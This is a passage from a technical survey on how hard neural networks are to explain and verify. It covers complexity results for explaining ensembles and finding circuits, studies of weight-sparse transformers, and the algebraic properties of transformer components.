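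ReLU networks are harder to explain because they can encode any logical formula. Deciding whether some input makes such a network output 1 means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Barceló and colleagues found that neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models, while counting is easier for trees.

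### A vote among readable models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when several models vote. Voting is a simple kind of composition. For example, a vote among linear classifiers is a network with one hidden layer of threshold units and an output threshold unit that counts their votes.

| Question | One tree | Vote among trees | One linear model | Vote among linear models |
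|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How few changes reverse the decision? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many combinations keep the decision? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
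| What are the Shapley values? | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The first four questions are in the same complexity classes for votes as for ReLU networks. Voting among neural networks does not change these classes, because such a vote is itself a neural network of similar size.

Checking a sufficient reason is computationally hard even for a combination of just two linear models. Bassan and colleagues prove this using the *subset sum* problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 7, the target is 16, and each input selects one number. One linear model votes yes if the selected numbers add up to at least 16, and the other if they add up to at most 16. If both must vote yes, the combined answer is yes only when the sum is exactly 16, as for $3+6+7$. With a target of 17, no selection works, so the answer is no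 whatever the inputs are, and the empty set is a sufficient reason. Checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason therefore solves the subset sum problem. The same construction shows that finding the smallest number of input changes that reverses the decision is also hard.

This example is hard only when its numbers have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can list all pairs of sums the two models can reach. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, but their proof needs five linear models. Counting is already hard for a single linear model, and so is computing Shapley values.

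Explaining a majority vote of many models is hard even if each model is tiny. A condition such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" can be written as a linear model with three binary inputs, $x_1-x_2+x_3\ge0$, or as a small decision tree. If $m$ such conditions are combined with $m-1$ models that always vote no, a yes majority requires all $m$ conditions to hold. Deciding whether any input gets a yes majority is therefore as hard as deciding whether a logical formula made of such conditions can be satisfied.

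For any fixed number of trees, however, every question in the table has a polynomial algorithm except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Every input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so an algorithm can go through all combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but 20 such trees have $10^{40}$. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for computing explanations than many shallow ones, though a person who wants to read the trees may prefer many shallow ones.

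### Finding the parts responsible

One can also ask which units, rather than which inputs, determined a decision. In interpretability research, a *circuit* is a subset of a network's units that produces the network's behaviour without the others. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that gives the right output for one input. If the circuit has to agree with the network on all inputs, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

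Using fewer layers does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues did find an effect of depth using a finer measure of difficulty. If a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse, then for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the fewest input changes that alter the output is harder with 35 hidden layers than with 5.

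A weaker kind of circuit is easy to find. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so removing units one after another in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some point. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million units. The units left just before it form a working circuit that certainly needs one of its units, but all the others may be superfluous.

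Even a circuit without superfluous units need not be the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which the output is the XOR of six units:

$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\,\mathrm{XOR}\,x_2,\quad x_1\,\mathrm{XOR}\,x_2,\quad x_2\,\mathrm{XOR}\,x_2 .$$

Most of these cancel, so the network computes $x_2$. The first unit alone is a circuit for this function. The second and fourth units together form another, because $x_1\,\mathrm{XOR}\,(x_1\,\mathrm{XOR}\,x_2)=x_2$, though neither unit works alone. Both circuits are correct on every input, but they suggest different explanations of how the network gets its answer.

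### Worst cases and trained networks

These hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast for every model, but the models that training produces may be easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their measure is not the human notion of interpretability. Programs for solving logical formulas can often handle large NP-complete problems, and Bassan and colleagues list several methods that use such programs to explain votes among trees.

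Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is appropriate while researchers know so little about the structure of trained networks. They add that existing methods often find circuits that fail outside the inputs used to test them, as expected if the problem is hard. That evidence is weak, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. But the theorems show that linear parts alone do not guarantee that the whole can be explained efficiently. That guarantee needs a further condition, such as a small number of trees.

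Small networks can be checked exactly. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image classifiers and required each circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every small change to the given images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by testing sample images met this requirement, depending on the data set. When a verification program checked each step of the search, all the resulting circuits met it. These circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

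The structure of a model can also make an exact check feasible. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) analyses a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks are enough to determine all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 are necessary for all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Because the classifier has the structure of a decision tree, Simas could check this by comparing leaves with different decisions to see whether the chosen blocks distinguish them, without trying every image.

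### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make language models traceable by removing most of their connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the hidden values to be nonzero at a time.

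Sparse layers can combine into a dense map, so a model with few nonzero weights is not necessarily simple as a whole. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for circuits that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well. A circuit consists of the nodes they kept, each a single unit or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. They replaced every other node with its average value over the training text.

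Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its number of connections, meaning nonzero weights between its nodes. At equal error on the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since the model performed a task much worse when the researchers removed only that task's circuit.

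They then traced three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One unit detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark.
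3. It copies the second unit's signal from there, and the model predicts the matching mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. If this description is correct, a very long list should dilute the average, and the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the description than good performance on the original task, because nobody had used the error to find the circuit.

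These tests cover only the chosen tasks. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts omitted from the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think one could understand the quotation circuit without choosing a task first, but that this would be difficult for the other two circuits. They have not explained how a whole model works, and they think more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

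Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones to reach the same ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Removing weights from a model after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that doing this to a vision transformer made its weights more modular, but not its computation.

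### Does the circuit describe the original model?

A circuit can perform a task well and still misrepresent how the full model does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. In two of three tasks, circuits were again smaller in sparse models than in a dense one. In the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin.

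Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name in it and "when" after one with a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. A search that can remove any combination of nodes can therefore construct a behaviour that the original model does not have.

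Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The two people had different genders in every example used to search for circuits, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. The full model did not depend on this shortcut. It was correct for 89% of the different-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones. However, many of the circuits used the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero in the same-gender sentences.

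Some nodes also changed their role. One detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. These results are a reason to doubt the search method, but not sparse training itself. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, though Drori acknowledges that they may be less faithful.

### Testing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when individual weights matter across text like that used in training, rather than on a chosen task. They take a sample of nonzero weights, set each weight to zero in turn, and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules that describe these places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

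A good rule has to pass two causal tests. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds must recover at least 75% of the lost prediction quality. Restoring it only where the rule does not hold must recover at most 25%. The rule may also apply to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always holds would say nothing about the weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the tests on new text:

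| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model is from Gao and colleagues, and the two trained on stories are from Drori. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. Changing which language model writes the rules can shift the percentages by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same with every rule writer.

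Sparse training therefore makes more weights readable in this sense, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Some may have a role that such short rules cannot express. Others have so little effect on their own that the test mostly measures noise. Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that do the same job. If two units both copy an input $x$ and the output is their OR, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both does not.

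A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. In one unit that responds to numbers, different input weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. This explains the unit in more detail than the label "detects numbers", but not how later layers use its output. Most rules depend on a single token or its immediate neighbours. None depends on whether the current position is inside an open string, although the circuit for closing strings has to carry that information across the whole string. The circuit does this through weights working together, so a list of rules for single weights would not reveal how.

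## Which properties survive in a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. It splits a text into tokens and represents each token by a vector. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. The first step, *attention*, moves information between tokens. For token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one attention head computes

$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j),\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}}+\dots+e^{s_{in}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,W_Vx_j .$$

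The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of a *query* from token $i$ and a *key* from token $j$, usually divided by a constant. The middle formula, *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the *value* vectors $W_Vx_j$. A layer has several heads, multiplies each head's output by another matrix, and adds the results.

In the second step, a *feed-forward block*, usually with one hidden layer, processes each token's vector separately. Both steps have skip (or residual) connections. Before each step, *normalisation* subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Most language models also have a *causal mask*, which sets $p_{ij}$ to 0 for every token $j$ after token $i$.

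The table treats the token vectors as the input. Its last column shows whether each output is independent of later tokens, a property that matters only for sequences.

| Part | Affine | Monotone, convex | Lipschitz | Permutation-equivariant | Independent of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding position vectors | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Normalisation | no | no | only with a constant in the divisor | yes | yes |
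| Attention without mask | no | no | only on bounded inputs | yes | no |
| Attention with causal mask | no | no | only on bounded inputs | no | yes |
| Feed-forward block | no | not in general | depends on the activation | yes | yes |
| Skip connection around a part | if the part is | if the part is | if the part is | if the part is | if the part is |
| Whole language model | no | no | yes, but known bounds are enormous | no | yes |

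### Linear for one prompt

Attention is not linear, because its weights $p_{ij}$ depend on the tokens. But if the weights are fixed, the output is a fixed weighted sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use this to analyse small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They imagine running a model on a prompt, recording its attention weights, and running it again with the recorded weights. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, the scores for the next token in this second run are a linear function of the tokens.

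Linear layers with skip connections can be multiplied out. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two frozen attention layers and $I$ leaves its input unchanged, then

$$(I+H_2)(I+H_1)=I+H_1+H_2+H_2H_1 .$$

Each term is a path through the model. On the direct path $I$, only the current token affects the prediction, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". The terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ pass through one layer each, and $H_2H_1$ passes through both. With 12 heads per layer, the four terms split into 169 paths.

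Elhage and colleagues used such paths to explain mistakes in one-layer models. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because "in" and "at" affect how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not which next words it then makes more likely. A linear path can still be hard to read, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix that describes one head's effect on the next token has 2.5 billion entries.

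Feed-forward blocks add another nonlinearity. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) handle it by training a substitute for these blocks, made of *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. With the best substitute in place and no further correction, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To analyse a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the remaining errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors.

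The input to each feature's activation is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as edges. Each edge combines all the linear paths between two features, through any number of attention heads and skip connections. The graphs are still large, but removing the less influential nodes typically makes them ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour they explain by 20%.

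### Why the result does not carry over to other prompts

With two one-dimensional tokens, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and all weight matrices set to 1, token 2's attention weight on itself is $e/(1+e)\approx0.731$, so its output is 0.731. If the attention weights are held fixed, the formula for this output is $0.269x_1+0.731x_2$. When $x_2$ doubles to 2, this formula gives 1.46, but the true output is 1.96 because token 2's attention weight on itself rises to 0.98.

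The formula is inaccurate even for tiny changes. Its slope in $x_2$ is 0.731, but the true slope is 1.124 because raising $x_2$ also changes the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point. Freezing can be less accurate than that, since here it gives the right value but the wrong slope.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze all the nonlinear factors in models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The resulting matrices reproduced the models' output vectors with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, but only for the exact input used to compute them. That accuracy alone is weak evidence, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output. The matrices are informative because they come from the models' own weights.

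Freezing also leaves out the reasons for the attention weights. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this word to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. A score $s_{ij}$ is linear in the query token's vector when the key token's vector is fixed, and vice versa. It is therefore a sum of terms that each pair a feature of one token with a feature of the other. In one example from the paper, a feature for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally" contributed to the scores. When Kamath and colleagues removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. This method explains the scores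 but only partly explains the attention weights, because each weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

### Monotonicity and convexity fail in attention

Softmax is not monotone. Its weights always add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights. For example, the scores $(0,0,0)$ give the weights $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and raising the first score to $\ln2\approx0.69$ gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Softmax is not convex either. Its weights vary with the scores but stay between 0 and 1, and a convex function on the whole line that is bounded above must be constant.

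Attention then multiplies these weights by values that depend on the same tokens. Suppose that a token with query 1 attends to two others, whose keys and values are $a$ and 0. The output is

$$\frac{a\,e^a}{e^a+1}.$$

Raising $a$ from $-5$ to $-1$ lowers the output from $-0.03$ to $-0.27$, because $a$ is still negative and its weight grows from 0.7% to 27%. The function is also not convex, because its values at $-9$ and $-1$ average $-0.135$, which is below its value of $-0.03$ at the midpoint $-5$.

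According to Golden, some feed-forward blocks also use the same formula, under the name Swish, as an activation function. Those blocks can therefore be non-monotone even with non-negative weights. Normalisation is not monotone either, because raising one entry of a vector raises the mean, which the layer subtracts from all the other entries.

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) make only the feed-forward steps of a transformer monotone. In T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, they order hidden vectors along chosen directions and use non-negative weights so that each feed-forward step, including its skip connection, preserves this order. They leave attention and normalisation unrestricted, and do not claim that the whole model is monotone.

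The change reduced the success rate of attacks from about 69% to 19%, but made summaries of ordinary texts slightly worse. An attack counted as successful if it lowered a standard score for summaries by more than 10%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the monotone blocks weaken the gradients that some attacks follow. If so, part of the improvement may come from harmful inputs being harder to find rather than fewer in number.

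### Attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that no number bounds the sensitivity of dot-product attention for all inputs. Their argument works with one-dimensional tokens. Set all weight matrices to 1 again, and take the tokens $t$, $M$ and $-M$. At $t=0$, all the first token's scores are 0, so it gives each token a weight of $\tfrac13$ and its output is 0. The slope of this output in $t$ is

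$$\frac{1+2M^2}{3},$$

which is 1 for $M=1$, 67 for $M=10$ and 6,667 for $M=100$. A small change in $t$ raises the score of one distant token and lowers that of the other, so the average moves quickly towards one of them. In general, the slope at 0 is $1/n$ plus the variance of the $n$ tokens, which can be as large as one likes. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not help.

Normalisation has a similar problem with vectors whose entries are almost equal. It turns $(5+\delta,\,5-\delta)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(5-\delta,\,5+\delta)$ into $(-1,1)$, for any $\delta>0$. The distance between the two vectors grows by a factor of $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 for $\delta=0.001$. Most implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the factor to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 316 for the common choice $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, unless learned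 weights increase it.

Some feed-forward blocks have no global Lipschitz bound either. The feed-forward block in Llama 3 multiplies two functions of its input, so its output can grow quadratically with the input.

### Ways to restore a bound

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and compute both with the same matrix. A token's distance to itself is then 0, so it gives itself at least as much weight as it gives any other token. In the example with $M=10$, the two distant tokens each have a weight of about $e^{-100}$, and the slope is close to 1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the Euclidean bound still grows like $\sqrt n\log n$.

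Limiting the size of the inputs also gives a bound, which grows like $\sqrt n$ according to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026). *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this limit is not very restrictive in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But having finitely many inputs directly limits only the size of the vectors entering the first layer, and the hidden vectors can grow from layer to layer.

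Normalisation before each step prevents this growth from reaching the attention heads. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) uses this to prove that a whole layer has a finite Lipschitz bound, although attention alone has none. Emadi measures the change in the most affected token, so the bound does not depend on the length of the text.

The bound is still too large to be of much use as a guarantee. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors with 768 entries. For a model with these dimensions, Emadi's formula gives about 700,000 for each attention step and about $10^{100}$ for all the layers together, even if every weight matrix and feed-forward block has Lipschitz constant 1.

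Bounds near a particular input can be lower because they can use the actual attention weights. Emadi proves that softmax is most sensitive when the weights can be divided into two groups that each add up to $\tfrac12$. Softmax is therefore as sensitive when two tokens have half the weight each as when a thousand tokens have equal weights, and its sensitivity disappears only when one token has all the weight. In three runs covering only the beginning of training for a model with 774 million parameters, the average largest weight rose from 0.01 to 0.17. But sensitivity stayed within 0.5% of its maximum for at least half of the sampled tokens.

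*LipsFormer* (2023) changes the normalisation instead, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Newhouse and colleagues point out that its published code sets $\varepsilon$ to 0 in another normalisation step, inside attention, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible. Their own transformers had either low accuracy or extremely large Lipschitz bounds.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output instead of adding it. With one-dimensional tokens, their layer updates a token $x$ to

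$$x-\eta\sum_jp_j\,Ay_j,$$

where the $y_j$ are the tokens it attends to, $A$ is a weight and the scores are $xAy_j$. If the $y_j$ stay fixed, the slope in $x$ is 1 minus $\eta$ times the variance of the values $Ay_j$ under the weights $p_j$. In the argument of Kim and colleagues, this kind of variance made the slope explode. Here it reduces the slope, which stays between $-1$ and 1 if $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by the largest $(Ay_j)^2$.

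The permitted $\eta$ depends on the size of the layer's inputs, so a designer has to choose it separately for each layer. Furuya and colleagues prove that stacks of such layers, alternating with suitable feed-forward blocks, are 1-Lipschitz in the token $x$ and can approximate a broad class of functions with this property. This bound applies when $x$ changes and the other tokens stay fixed. When the other tokens change, the Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on the number of layers.

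### Word order breaks equivariance

Without position information or a mask, attention is permutation-equivariant. Each score depends only on the vectors of its two tokens, so reordering the tokens only reorders the scores. Every token then gives each of the others the same weight as before, and the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives this proof using permutation matrices. Normalisation and feed-forward blocks apply the same function to every token, so they are equivariant too. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) shows by induction over layers that the whole network is also equivariant.

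For language, this property is a defect. Each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog", so the model could not tell who bites whom. Designers therefore add information about positions. Giving every position its own vector leaves no equivariance, as *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) explains. If the scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, as in the common *rotary* encoding, attention remains equivariant under shifts. This equivariance is exact only for an endless sequence, because a real text has a beginning and an end, just as an image has borders.

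A causal mask breaks permutation equivariance even without position vectors, because the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens. Suppose a start marker has a 1 in a coordinate where all other tokens have a 0. A head that weights all visible tokens equally then outputs $1/k$ in that coordinate at position $k$, which reveals the position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points out that this loss of equivariance makes it possible to train language models without position vectors.

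### No output depends on later tokens

The mask also provides a guarantee that survives composition exactly, and the preserved-relation test proves it. For a position $k$, let $R_k$ contain all pairs of sequences whose vectors are identical at positions 1 to $k$. Every part of the network preserves this relation:

- Adding position vectors adds the same vector to both sequences at each position.
- Normalisation and feed-forward blocks treat each position separately, so identical vectors give identical results.
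- Masked attention at a position $i\le k$ uses only positions 1 to $i$. These are identical in both sequences, and so are the scores, the weights and the average.
- A skip connection adds two pairs of sequences that agree up to position $k$, so their sums agree there too.

The whole network therefore preserves $R_k$ for every $k$. Two texts that begin with the same $k$ tokens get identical outputs at those positions, whatever follows. This holds for all weights and, unlike a Lipschitz bound, does not weaken as layers are added. In practice, masked tokens have a weight of exactly 0, but a longer text can change the order in which the software adds numbers and so alter the last digits of the outputs.

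Language models depend on this guarantee. During training, a model can predict every next token of a text in a single run, because no prediction can be influenced by the token it predicts or any later one. During generation, the software can reuse the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, because new tokens cannot change them. For the same reason, edges in attribution graphs never lead from a later position to an earlier one.

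A single non-causal part can make the whole model non-causal, whether it is an attention layer without a mask or a normalisation layer that computes its standard deviation over all positions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that in models with a separate encoder, such as T5, the encoder attends in both directions, so the guarantee of causality does not apply to it.

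If each layer can use input from just one token ahead, the guarantee weakens by one token per layer. Inputs to a layer that agree up to position $k+1$ give outputs that agree up to position $k$, so after 12 layers, an output can depend on the next 12 tokens.

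## Can a property be proved for the whole network when its layers lack it?

A property can often be proved for the whole network even when its layers lack it, because the usual rules for layers are stricter than the property requires. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks that are monotone in chosen inputs although many of their weights have the wrong sign. In the largest of four examples, the product of the weights is negative along 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from those inputs to the output.

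The gap is just as wide for convexity. Gagneux and colleagues drew 10,000 random networks for each of several small shapes. A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units has a one in 64 chance of satisfying the sign rule for input-convex networks, but about four times that proportion were convex. Adding one unit more than doubled this factor.

### Passing sets through the layers

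*Interval propagation* starts with a range for each input and computes a range for every later value. Adding the ranges $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ gives $[a+c,\,b+d]$, subtracting the second from the first gives $[a-d,\,b-c]$, and ReLU turns $[a,b]$ into $[\mathrm{ReLU}(a),\mathrm{ReLU}(b)]$. By induction over layers, each range contains every value that can occur at that point in the network. This works for any layers, whether or not they are monotone or convex.

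The disadvantage is a loss of precision. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the computed range for $x-x$ is $[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1]$, although the result is always 0. The range is too wide because the calculation does not use the fact that both terms are the same number.

Such losses can multiply with depth. Suppose that each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and that both inputs are between $-1$ and 1:

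| Layers | True range of each coordinate | Range from interval propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\pm1.41$ | $\pm1.41$ |
| 2 | $\pm1$ | $\pm2$ |
| 4 | $\pm1$ | $\pm4$ |
| 8 | $\pm1$ | $\pm16$ |

Eight rotations return every point to its starting position, but the computed ranges are 16 times too wide.

Splitting each input's range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. With ten pieces, the computed range for $x-x$ shrinks to $[-0.1,0.1]$. But ten pieces for each of $d$ inputs make $10^d$ combinations to check.

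More precise methods bound each value by affine functions instead of fixed numbers, so $x-x$ cancels to 0. A ReLU still requires an approximation. If its input $z$ is between $-1$ and 1, then

$$0\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\tfrac12(z+1).$$

For $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2. Affine upper bounds on the two ReLU terms add up to $\tfrac12(x+1)+\tfrac12(-x+1)=1$, which is the true maximum.

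The same technique works for slopes. A ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so the slope of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ lies in $(-1)\cdot[0,1]\cdot(-1)=[0,1]$. The function is therefore monotone and 1-Lipschitz despite its two negative weights. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is also monotone, but the technique can't prove it because the computed range, $[0,2]-[0,1]=[-1,2]$, includes negative slopes. A proof requires knowing which units can be on together.

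### Guarantees that depend on earlier layers

A component needs a property only on the values that earlier components can produce. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* uses this fact by showing that the first component's outputs lie in some set and that the second component has the property on that set. For example, $|y|$ is monotone for $y\ge0$, though not on the whole real line. ReLU is monotone and never outputs a negative number, so $|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)|$ is monotone.

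The finite Lipschitz bound for transformer layers described earlier relies on the same reasoning, because normalisation guarantees the bounded inputs that attention needs.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to deep networks by splitting them into blocks with one hidden layer each. They use interval propagation to bound the values that can enter each block, then check that the block is monotone on that range. If every block passes, the network is monotone. Checking blocks allows more networks than checking single layers, which would only test the signs of the weights. But a monotone network can still fail this test if one block reverses order and a later one restores it. Liu and colleagues therefore train every block to be monotone.

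These guarantees hold only for the inputs assumed at the start. If the proof covers inputs between 0 and 1 and the network receives 1.2, the first assumption is false, so none of the later guarantees apply.

### Checking monotonicity

To check a block, Liu and colleagues search for its smallest slope. With one hidden layer, the slope in a given input is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on. For $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ it is

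$$2z_1-z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 if the corresponding unit is on and 0 if it is off. The combination $z_1=0$, $z_2=1$ would give a slope of $-1$, but it requires $x\le0$ and $x\ge1$ at once. The smallest possible slope is therefore 0, and the function is monotone.

Finding the network's smallest slope is, in general, a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. With 100 hidden units, a commercial solver needed less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables. But the solver can stop early and report a lower bound on the slope. If that bound is not negative, the network is monotone.

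On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, their networks were 68.8% accurate, compared with 67.3% for networks of the same size with non-negative weights. Sartor and colleagues' networks, which are monotone by construction, later reached 69.5%. The two results may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that a better choice of layers can also remove the disadvantage in accuracy.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a solver to search directly for a violation, meaning two inputs that differ in one coordinate, where the larger input gives the smaller output. The solver handles logical combinations of linear inequalities, so it can represent each ReLU exactly. If no such pair exists, the network is monotone in that coordinate. Finding the worst violation for one input took 48 minutes on a network with three layers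 of 12 units that predicts cars' fuel consumption.

They avoid most of this work by correcting each prediction instead of checking the network. The corrected output is the highest value that the network gives at the actual input or at any input with lower values of the monotone features:

$$f^{u}(x)=\max_{x'\le x}f(x').$$

Suppose a network predicts prices of 200, 230 and 220 for houses with two, three and four rooms. The corrected price for four rooms is 230, the highest of the three predictions. Raising $x$ only adds candidates to the maximum, so $f^u$ is monotone whatever the network computes. With several monotone features, the search must vary them together, because combining separate searches for each feature can give a result that is not monotone.

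Correcting a prediction takes a few seconds, since one of the two inputs is already known. Every prediction needs a new search, and the search takes longer on larger networks. Accuracy hardly changed on the four data sets that Sivaraman and colleagues tested.

### Penalties during training

The training penalties mentioned earlier take less computation than these checks but do not guarantee monotonicity. Liu and colleagues penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random points in each training step. With this penalty alone, the smallest slope always ended up slightly below zero. They therefore penalise small positive slopes too, and make the penalty ten times stronger whenever the network fails the exact check, which is what provides the guarantee.

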